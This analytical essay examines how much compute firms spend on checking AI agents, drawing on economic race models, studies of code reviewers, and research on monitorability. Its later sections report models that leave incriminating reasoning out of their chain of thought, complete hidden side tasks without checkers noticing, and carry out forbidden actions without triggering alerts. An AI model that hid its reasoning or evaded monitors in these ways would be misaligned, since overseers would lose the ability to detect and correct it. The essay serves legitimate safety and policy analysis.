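Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the worry about checking to the whole economy. Their model gives every task two costs. The first is the cost to automate it:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × knowledge)

This cost falls as compute grows and as public and company-owned knowledge accumulates. The second is the cost to verify the result:

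cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time until the truth about an outcome emerges. It is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay toward the cost of checking, even if the expert spends only an afternoon on it, because somebody is responsible for the outcome until then. Experience lowers the cost by letting an expert anticipate the outcome. But if wages rise faster than experience, the best experts become more expensive per check.

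A task is cheap to automate if the first cost is below the human wage. It is affordable to verify if the second is below the most that anyone will pay for safety on that task. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If those shares are 80% and 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The Runaway Risk Zone is the set of tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to verify. It can be larger than the gap, because people can also afford to verify some tasks that agents can't do cheaply. If only 40% of all tasks are both cheap for agents to do and affordable for people to verify, the zone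 contains 80% minus 40%, or 40% of all tasks.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because compute keeps growing and human time doesn't. They also argue that automation removes the junior work through which people learn to verify, and that experts' corrections become training data for the next agents. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how many real tasks fall into each zone.

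### When the verifier is an AI

In this model, the cost of verification is the cost of human time. A shortage of experts doesn't mean that checking needs much compute, and AI checkers already do things that human reviewers tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several said an AI reviewer had gone through the code behind a paper, and one said a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

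Catalini and colleagues' model allows for AI verification. An AI check costs ξ / K, where K is the amount of compute and ξ is a constant, and the cost to verify is the lower of this and the human cost. As K grows, an AI check on any task eventually becomes affordable. So even within the model, the claim that verification stays too expensive doesn't apply to AI checkers.

The model also gives little information about the overhead ratio. In its simplified version, automating a task of difficulty i costs i / K and checking it with AI costs ξ / K, so the ratio is ξ / i. Cheaper compute lowers both costs in the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio could be 0.05 or 2 depending on ξ, which Catalini and colleagues don't estimate. They also assume that checking a hard task costs no more than checking an easy one. If hard tasks lack certificates and a checker has to redo them,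 ξ should rise with i, and the ratio would stay high for the work that people most want to delegate.

Catalini and colleagues' main objection to AI verification is its quality. If the agent and the checker share blind spots, more work passes as verified while more of it departs from what people wanted. They call this false confidence and represent it with a penalty for correlated errors, which they assume is much larger than 1. Kohli's measurements support the idea that AI systems share errors but don't show how large the penalty should be.

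The feedback delay partly affects checking too. An AI checker can read an investment proposal in seconds, but it can't find out any sooner whether the company will succeed. It can still catch a false figure immediately, which is enough for many kinds of misconduct. Measuring the checker's recall on investment decisions is harder because it requires past cases with known outcomes. If a decision takes ten years to prove right or wrong, those cases accumulate slowly however much compute the developer buys.

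## The case that competition, not technology, sets the level of checking

A firm can have a good, cheap checker and still use it too little. The firm pays for every check, but much of the harm that checks prevent would fall on other people, and a rival that checks less may offer the same work sooner or at a lower price. If this third position is right, the amount of checking depends mostly on what firms gain and lose by checking.

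### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river. Similarly, an agent that leaks hospital records harms patients who never chose to use it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea to AI companies. Customers, liability law and regulation normally push companies to make safe products, but Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, argue that these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't tell how safe a complex model is, developers have trouble measuring it, and regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse for anyone to hold one company responsible. A very large harm may also exceed what a company can pay. If a firm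 worth $10 billion runs agents that could do $1 trillion of damage, it stands to lose at most 1% of that amount.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from agents' misconduct can be all three. A password stolen by an agent may lead to a break-in at a different company a year later, and nobody may connect the break-in to the agent. Catalini and colleagues conclude that running unverified agents can become rational for each firm, because the firm keeps the gains while the risks spread across the economy.

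Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't think this is true. They use the assumption as a worst case, since other motives, such as employees' concern about the effects of their work, mostly favour safety.

### How a race adds to the pressure

Even a monopolist would ignore some harm to outsiders, but competition gives firms another reason to cut precautions, even if a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a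 disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

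safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

A team that slightly reduces its precautions becomes a little more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those are half of all cases with two teams and only a fifth with five, so a team in a race with more competitors has less to lose by reducing precautions.

For an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

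| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. Knowing more about capabilities usually raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it drops its precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 produces a safety level of 0.3, and so a 70% chance of disaster. However, adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

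Cheap checking corresponds to a high μ, because skipping precautions then helps a team little compared with differences in capability. If μ rises from 2 to 10, the risk with two fully informed teams falls from 42% to about 10%. The model therefore partly supports the optimists, although close rivals still have a reason to cut even small delays.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger fraction of them goes to speed. Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that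 a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues call such a race a collective action problem. The companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care. If they all cut back, their positions in the race stay about the same and their systems are more dangerous.

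Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom in the same way is that regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for safety failures. Their paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if others don't reciprocate, little to gain by exploiting others' restraint, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. Cheap checking helps with two of these, because a firm loses little by checking when its rivals don't and gains little by secretly stopping. Trust is harder to establish, because a company can't easily see how much of its rivals' agent activity is checked.

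Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a shared risk of disaster can sometimes restrain firms that care only about profit. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when that risk is low, but racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist.

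Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge raises the risk comes from a different game, in which teams choose once rather than watching each other and responding. If rivals can see each other's monitoring budgets, those budgets are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game, because firms can revise them at any time.

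### Dividing compute between performance and safety

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its safety is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants. α and β measure how well extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

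If a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its safety figure changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19% when θ = 0.5 but worsen by 29% when θ = 2. Cheaper compute makes a race between identical firms more dangerous whenever θ is greater than α/β. Falling compute prices would therefore not be enough to make agents safe if more capable agents were much harder to check.

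### How much checking a firm would buy

These models deal with safety in general. A simpler model, which is only illustrative, can show how a firm might set its monitoring budget. Let m be the firm's overhead ratio, and measure all costs as multiples of the agents' own compute bill. The firm chooses m to minimise

c × m + λ × H × e^(−km)

Here c is the cost of each unit of overhead, including lost sales, so c is 1 if compute is the only cost. H is the expected harm without checking, λ is the share of that harm the firm bears, k is the effectiveness of checking, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

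Extra checking raises the first term at a rate of c and lowers the second at a rate of λHk × e^(−km). The firm stops where the two rates are equal, which gives

fraction of risk remaining = c / (λHk)

m = ln(λHk / c) / k

Suppose H = 10, meaning unchecked agents would do harm worth ten times their compute bill. With k = 20, each additional 3.5 percentage points of overhead halves the remaining risk. The table also shows a much less effective checker (k = 2) and one twice as effective (k = 40).

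| The firm's position | k = 2 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm (λ = 1, c = 1) | 150% overhead, 5% of risk remains | 26% overhead, 0.5% remains | 15% overhead, 0.25% remains |
| Bears a tenth of the harm (λ = 0.1, c = 1) | 35% overhead, 50% remains | 15% overhead, 5% remains | 9% overhead, 2.5% remains |
| Bears a tenth, and lost sales double the cost (λ = 0.1, c = 2) | No checking | 12% overhead, 10% remains | 7% overhead, 5% remains |

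With k = 20 and a compute bill of $1 million, a firm that bears all the harm spends about $265,000 on checking and leaves $50,000 of expected harm. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm spends $115,000 less on checking and leaves $500,000 of expected harm. Its own share of that is also $50,000, so it has no financial reason to check more. Lost sales lead the firm to cut another $35,000 from checking, which raises the expected harm to $1 million.

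Doubling k from 20 to 40 halves the remaining risk in every row, but the risk in the last row is still twenty times that in the first. The firm uses part of the improvement to spend less on checking. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm cuts its overhead from 15% to 9%, and its remaining risk falls from 5% to 2.5%. If it had kept its overhead at 15%, the risk would have fallen to 0.25%.

A firm does no checking if λHk is no more than c. With k = 20, the first dollar of checking prevents $200 of harm, so a firm that bears less than 0.5% of the harm would save less than a dollar by spending it. If lost sales double the cost of checking, the threshold rises to 1%. In the k = 2 column, where checking is less effective, even a firm that bears a tenth of the harm stops checking if lost sales double the cost, so competition is most dangerous when checking is also expensive.

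An agreement among firms to check equally would solve only part of the problem. No firm would lose sales to a less careful rival, so c would return to 1. With k = 20, the remaining risk would fall from 10% to 5%. Reducing it to 0.5% would require firms to bear the harm that now falls on outsiders, for example through liability.

### Testing the assumptions

In the model, enough checking can remove almost all risk, but shared blind spots may prevent this. Suppose that 5% of the risk cannot be removed. With k = 20, the remaining risk in the three rows becomes 5.5%, 10% and 15%, so the last row has less than three times the risk of the first, instead of twenty times. A firm that bore all the harm would then gain far more from a checker without those blind spots than from spending more on checking.

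The model also treats H as fixed, but a firm with a better checker might give its agents riskier work, such as making payments without approval. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls this risk compensation, using a model by Robert Trager and colleagues. Firms can use a safety breakthrough to build more capable and riskier systems, and competition can wipe out the whole safety benefit. Small safety improvements reduce risk more reliably when firms are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they can't easily trade the extra safety for more performance.

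In the illustrative model, the remaining harm is c / (λk) whatever the value of H, because the firm responds to greater danger with more checking. But riskier work leaves more harm if it is also harder to check, or if outsiders bear a larger share of the harm.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that risk compensation removes only part of the benefit of safety improvements. Gan models three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In the main scenario, the labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, that chance would fall to 63%. Because the labs speed up in response, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain.

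According to Gan, racing labs would accept another month of delay only if it lowered their cumulative hazard, a measure of total catastrophe risk, by at least 0.083. Labs deciding together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the prize for leading the market, and much less from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other two.

In the illustrative model, by contrast, harm to outsiders raises the remaining risk tenfold, while lost sales only double it. Gan counts a catastrophe's harm to the labs but not to the public, which makes harm to outsiders look less important. Gan also chose the strength of the contest for the prize to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the contest's importance is largely an assumption. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the 0.083 falls to 0.017.

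The race models also assume that being first is valuable. A Lawfare article disputes this, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new methods, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect an early leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can even delay deployment, because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. If a lead is worth little, a firm loses few sales by checking and c stays close to 1, but the firm still has no reason to pay for harm to outsiders.

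### Why a firm might check more

Customers may pay for reliability. If the extra revenue covers half the cost of checking, c falls to 0.5. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm then raises its overhead from 15% to 18%, and the remaining risk falls from 5% to 2.5% (with k = 20). Jensen and colleagues point out that safety may not make a firm less competitive if buyers insist on it, as they probably would with self-driving cars. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete on verification as agents make ordinary output cheap, and to sell guaranteed outcomes. A company that guarantees an outcome bears more of the cost when its agents fail.

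However, buyers mostly reward the reliability they can see. A bank will notice if an agent miscalculates interest, but it may not notice, or be harmed, if the agent misuses a stranger's data.

Checking may also speed up the work by catching mistakes before they require expensive repairs. The firm bears nearly all the cost of these mistakes, so λ is close to 1. If the same checker also catches misconduct that hurts outsiders, the outsiders benefit at no extra cost. Suppose the firm bears $3 million of the $10 million in expected harm, and its share comes entirely from ordinary mistakes. A single checker that catches both mistakes and misconduct equally well would leave 1.7% of the total risk. But if catching misconduct requires a separate checker, a firm that bears none of that harm has no financial reason to run it.

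A serious accident could also cost a firm more than years of monitoring. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, expects developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash. The 1979 accident at that American plant damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation. Fear of a similar accident gives every developer a reason to be careful, but if one developer caused an accident, its rivals would share the damage.

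The strength of this incentive depends on how likely an accident is. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion a year on its agents' compute and would lose $10 billion in a major accident, enough to pay for 67 years of checking at 15% overhead. If the chance of an accident without checking is 1% a year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. With k = 20 and c = 1, the firm would then choose an overhead of only 3.5%, which would halve the risk. At a 5% chance, it would choose about 12%. If only one accident in five were traced back to the firm, a 1% chance would not justify any checking. These figures are based on average losses, and a firm that feared bankruptcy would spend more.

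*To regulate or not* (2019) models customers who abandon a firm when they discover that it has cut corners. Suppose that two firms divide a market in proportion to their speed, that an unsafe firm is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and that precautions cost 10% of the market's value. A careful firm with a careful rival earns 40% of that value each round. An unsafe firm with the same rival earns 60%, or nothing if customers find out. Counting only these sales, cutting corners pays unless the chance of discovery exceeds one in three each round. The threshold falls to 18% if the rival is unsafe, because a careful firm takes the whole market when customers discover that its rival has cut corners.

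People in a race may not respond to danger as these calculations assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a player forward faster and brought a larger immediate reward, but increased the chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so.

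The finding about opponents comes from an exploratory analysis, and people playing a short game may behave differently from a company with a legal department and billions of dollars at stake. Still, the finding suggests that a firm's spending on monitoring may depend more on what its rivals appear to be doing than on its own estimate of the danger.

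## How much a checker finds for each unit of compute, and whether more capable agents cost more to check

A firm's choice of monitoring budget depends on how much risk each extra unit of checking removes. In the illustrative model of that choice, this quantity is k, with values of 2, 20 and 40 but no evidence for any of them. Several studies now come close to measuring it. Some measure how much more a checker finds when it has more compute, and others test the same checkers on more capable agents.

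### Finding known bugs on a small budget

To see how much compute a code reviewer needs, Trębacz and colleagues collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had pointed out and people had confirmed. They then had a newer reviewer examine the same code changes with different limits on its reasoning, and counted how many of those problems it found.

Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate, so they save people's time more than they prevent bugs. For example, if a larger budget cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 5% across 1,000 harmless changes, people would have 50 fewer alerts to check. At five minutes an alert, that would save them over four hours.

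The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in AI-written code than in code by people, and its recall fell faster as the budget shrank. Cutting the review budget therefore reduces recall most for the kind of work that agents produce. This may be partly because the reviewer shares blind spots with the coding agent, but the problems in AI-written code may also just be subtler.

The test also counted only problems that somebody had already found. For example, a set of changes might have 100 serious bugs, of which the earlier reviewer found 40. If the new reviewer finds 36 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 46%. Bugs that one AI reviewer has found are probably easier than average for another to find, so the low-budget results are probably too favourable.

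Figures from everyday use avoid this problem but don't measure recall. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. If each flagged change received one comment, about one in six reviews of the agent's work would lead to a correction.

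OpenAI chose lower recall and fewer false alarms because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A checker looking for sabotage might need higher recall even if that means more false alarms, which would take more human attention to review.

In the cheapest kind of review, the model reads only the changed lines. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the codebase and run code. The simple formula for the overhead ratio counts only the agent's own record, so it omits this extra reading. A checker that reads 50,000 tokens of other code alongside a 100,000-token record costs about 50% more than the formula predicts.

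### Choosing an answer and catching misconduct

Other research on dividing compute between work and checks looks at a different task, picking the best of several answers. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studies a model that writes many solutions to a problem while a verifier reasons about each one, possibly several times. As the compute budget grows, the best results come from increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications per solution. If these rates are powers of the budget, as they usually are in scaling laws, and verification takes up most of the compute, then a budget 100 times as large should be used for about 16 to 22 times as many solutions and 5 to 6 times as many verifications of each.

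The overhead ratio rises with the number of verifications. If each one costs half as much as a solution, four per solution give a ratio of 2, and twenty give a ratio of 10. The developer is paying for better answers here and can stop whenever the improvement isn't worth the money, so these ratios are less alarming than they would be if safety required them. A verifier is worth its cost only if it beats majority voting, which needs no verifier because the model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen.

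Neither method carries over well to misconduct. Majority voting works when right answers agree and wrong ones differ. But it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database, even if nineteen other runs would have left the database alone.

Choosing between answers is also easier for a checker than judging a single run. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and the model it checks is right half the time. Using the verifier to choose between two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. If it looks for misconduct with the same accuracy, and misconduct occurs in one run in 10,000, it flags about 2,500 harmless runs for every real case it catches. Choosing an answer only requires ranking the candidates, whereas a verifier checking a single run has to decide whether that run is bad enough to stop, with nothing to compare it with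 and possibly with an agent trying to look innocent.

### How the record grows with the task

More capable agents take on longer tasks, which leave more to check. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, measured how many tokens agents use on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and the tokens by about 1,000, so each doubling of the task's length roughly triples the tokens.

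The checker's reading grows in the same proportion as the agent's work, so the overhead ratio doesn't have to rise. False alarms are a bigger problem. A billion-token record fills 10,000 pieces of 100,000 tokens each. If the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of the pieces, an innocent week-long run produces about ten false alarms. To get that down to one false alarm in every ten runs, the checker would need a false alarm rate of 0.001% for each piece. (If AISI's token counts include text that an agent rereads at each step, the record that a checker has to read once is much shorter.)

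AISI also found that extra compute helps agents most where they can test their own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is missing or late. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. If the same is true of checkers, a larger monitoring budget will raise recall on software much more than on advice.

### What a checker gains from an agent's reasoning

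METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much reading an agent's chain of thought helps a checker. It gave each agent a main task and a second task to complete without the checker noticing. The checkers scored how suspicious each run was, and METR set the threshold so that each checker flagged 5% of innocent runs.

When GPT-5 completed the second task, checkers that saw only its actions and outputs caught it 52% of the time on average, compared with 80% for checkers that also read its reasoning. (METR's introduction gives a gain of more than 50 percentage points, which doesn't match these averages.) The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and checkers already caught it very often without them.

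These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more compute a checker needs when it can't see the agent's reasoning. If a checker that catches 52% of cases looked a second time, and the second look were independent of the first, the two together would catch 77%. Reaching 80% would take about 2.2 looks, and so at least twice the compute. False alarms could also rise, since two looks that each flag 5% of innocent runs could together flag nearly 10%. In practice, repeated looks miss many of the same things, as they did in Dong's test. And if the only sign of misconduct was in the reasoning, looking at the actions again won't find it.

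OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* varied the checker's compute. Its evaluations test, for instance, whether a checker can tell that a model cheated on a test, or that a hint in the question changed the model's reasoning. The paper scores checkers by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the checker doesn't flag. A checker with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.76, and one that flags everything scores 0.

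Giving a weak checker more time to reason improved its results against a strong agent. Access to the agent's chain of thought improved them further and increased the gain from each extra unit of compute. A checker that lost this access would therefore start from worse results and need more compute for each improvement.

The second effect can be much larger than the first. In an invented example, a checker that reads the reasoning has a recall of 60% and gains five percentage points each time its compute doubles. Without the reasoning, it starts at 50% and gains two points per doubling. Reaching 70% takes two doublings with the reasoning, or four times the original compute, and ten doublings without it, or about 1,000 times. A developer would switch to a more capable checker or accept lower recall long before using that much compute.

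### Paying agents to show their reasoning

A developer can also spend money on making the agent easier to check. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A developer could run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large one that reasons briefly, and get the same quality of work while catching more misconduct. This takes more total compute, and OpenAI's researchers call the extra compute a monitorability tax.

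The overhead ratio hides this extra compute because it counts as the agent's own work. Suppose the large model uses 100 units of compute on a task and the checker uses 20, for a ratio of 0.2. If the smaller model uses 130 units and the checker still uses 20, the ratio falls to about 0.15, but the total rises from 120 units to 150. Running the large model unchecked would take only 100 units, so oversight has added 50%.

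Asking the agent's model follow-up questions may be cheaper. The same research found that checkers did better when they could do this and read the reasoning behind the model's answers. In the earlier example of a 100-step run on GPT-6.2 Astra, the agent's bill was $3.44. Having the model reread the 100,000-token transcript from the cache and write a 2,000-token reply would cost $0.12, and having the checker read the reply would add about $0.02, for a total of 4% of the agent's bill. But follow-up questions, like longer reasoning, help only if the model's written reasoning reflects why it acted as it did.

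### Agents that write down less

In 2025 the written reasoning of the best models was a good guide to what they were doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to rate whether a person could follow other models' reasoning, and whether the reasoning contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult problems. *Monitoring Monitorability* found no material decline in monitorability when o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max went through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Early in 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, even when they were told what to leave out.

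OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the problem may be largely limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning. Monitoring seems to have become harder since. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at getting past checks of its reasoning.

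Researchers at AISI had expected something like this. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to warn that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had test results showing that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the work.

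One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that can do maths this way may not be able to plan misconduct this way. Still, a checker can't read reasoning that a model never wrote, and the amount of thinking a model can do without writing has grown quickly.

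Checkers that read only actions also did worse against recent models. In the least protected of AISI's simulations, 45% of the forbidden attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected successes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The checker caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions, so its recall fell mainly on simple misconduct, which gives a checker little to examine however much compute it has.

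When agents are harder to monitor, it is also harder to tell whether their behaviour has improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the checker caught the same share of serious misbehaviour in both models, such misbehaviour fell by about half. If it caught 80% of Sol's but only 60% of Astra's, the fall was only about a third.

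OpenAI has responded partly by monitoring every customer session in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, at what the system card calls "significant compute cost". It is also looking for auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. One candidate is activation probes, which work whether or not the model writes anything down.

### Whether checkers improve as fast as agents

Checkers usually improve as agents do, so the trend in checking costs depends on which improves more. METR compared models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. Checkers with longer time horizons caught more, while agents with longer ones succeeded unnoticed more often. When checkers couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons helped predict how often this happened.

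If that relationship holds, a developer can double both time horizons and expect about the same recall. A developer that saves money by keeping last year's small checker would lose recall as its agents improve. The checker's relative size, s in the overhead ratio, can therefore stay constant, but it can't keep shrinking without reducing recall.

METR's evidence is thin, with only six main tasks and nine second tasks. The agents had no special training in concealment, and most did little to hide what they were doing. A run counted as uncaught only if the agent completed the second task, so part of the trend may reflect greater competence instead of better concealment. METR found no convincing link between the length of a task and how easy it was to monitor. In many of the checkers' failures, the checker noticed the odd behaviour but didn't find it suspicious enough to flag. A more capable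 checker might flag such behaviour without reading anything more.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the same contest with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They had many models play both sides of four games and gave each model one score as a checker and another as an opponent. The checker's chance of winning is

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − checker's score) / 400))

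The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 9% with a 400-point disadvantage. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general capability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

| Game | Checker's job | Who gains more from greater capability | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Checker | 13.5% |
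| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Checker | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | Checker | 9.4% |

The success rates are for a chain of checkers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, assuming the best number of steps for each game. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

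The third column matters more for the trend in costs. Suppose that each extra point of general capability adds one point to the opponent's score in a game but only half a point to the checker's. If both models improve by 200 points in general capability, the opponent gains 100 points on the checker, and the checker's win rate in a previously even contest falls from 50% to 36%. To keep the contest even, the checker's general capability would have to improve by 400 points. In three of the four games, the checker gains more than the opponent, so upgrading both together makes checking more reliable at the same overhead ratio.

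It is worrying that the opponent gains more in Backdoor Code, because that game is the closest to agents' everyday work. But Engels and colleagues found that stronger models won more often there because more of their planted flaws worked. Once a flaw worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the checker.

All four games are much simpler than real agent work. The flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people, and the escape took place in a story narrated by another model. The models were also instructed to misbehave, which may differ from misbehaving on their own. Engels and colleagues measured differences in capability, so it remains unknown how much compute a checker needs to make up a 400-point gap, or whether compute alone can do it.

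### From recall to a monitoring budget

METR's two averages can at least show which values of k are plausible. If recall is treated as the share of risk that checking removes, then

k = −ln(1 − recall) / overhead ratio

METR compared checkers by capability, so the overhead ratios in the table are assumptions. They are 0.125 for a checker one-tenth the agent's size and 1.25 for one of the same size.

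| | Overhead ratio of 0.125 | Overhead ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Checker reads the reasoning (80% recall) | k = 12.9 | k = 1.3 |
| Checker sees only actions and outputs (52% recall) | k = 5.9 | k = 0.6 |

For the earlier value of 20 to hold, a checker one-tenth the agent's size would have to catch 92% of misconduct. That is a higher rate than METR's average, though the agents and checkers METR tested are now more than a year old.

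One firm in the earlier model bears a tenth of the harm, with unchecked harm worth ten times its compute bill and no lost sales. If a small checker is good enough and can read the agent's reasoning, the firm chooses an overhead of 20% and leaves 8% of the risk. Without the reasoning, it chooses 30% and leaves 17%. If the firm needs a full-sized checker, it chooses 20% and leaves 78% of the risk even when the reasoning is readable. Without the reasoning, checking is not worth its cost to the firm. Losing readable reasoning therefore does the most damage where checking is already expensive and outsiders bear most of the harm.

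This calculation assumes that every extra unit of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. OpenAI's code reviewer instead found most of the bugs it was going to find with little compute, and more compute mainly reduced false alarms. For ordinary bugs, that supports the optimists' view that a low overhead ratio can provide most of the available protection. It also means that a firm using ten times as much compute might catch few of the remaining bugs.

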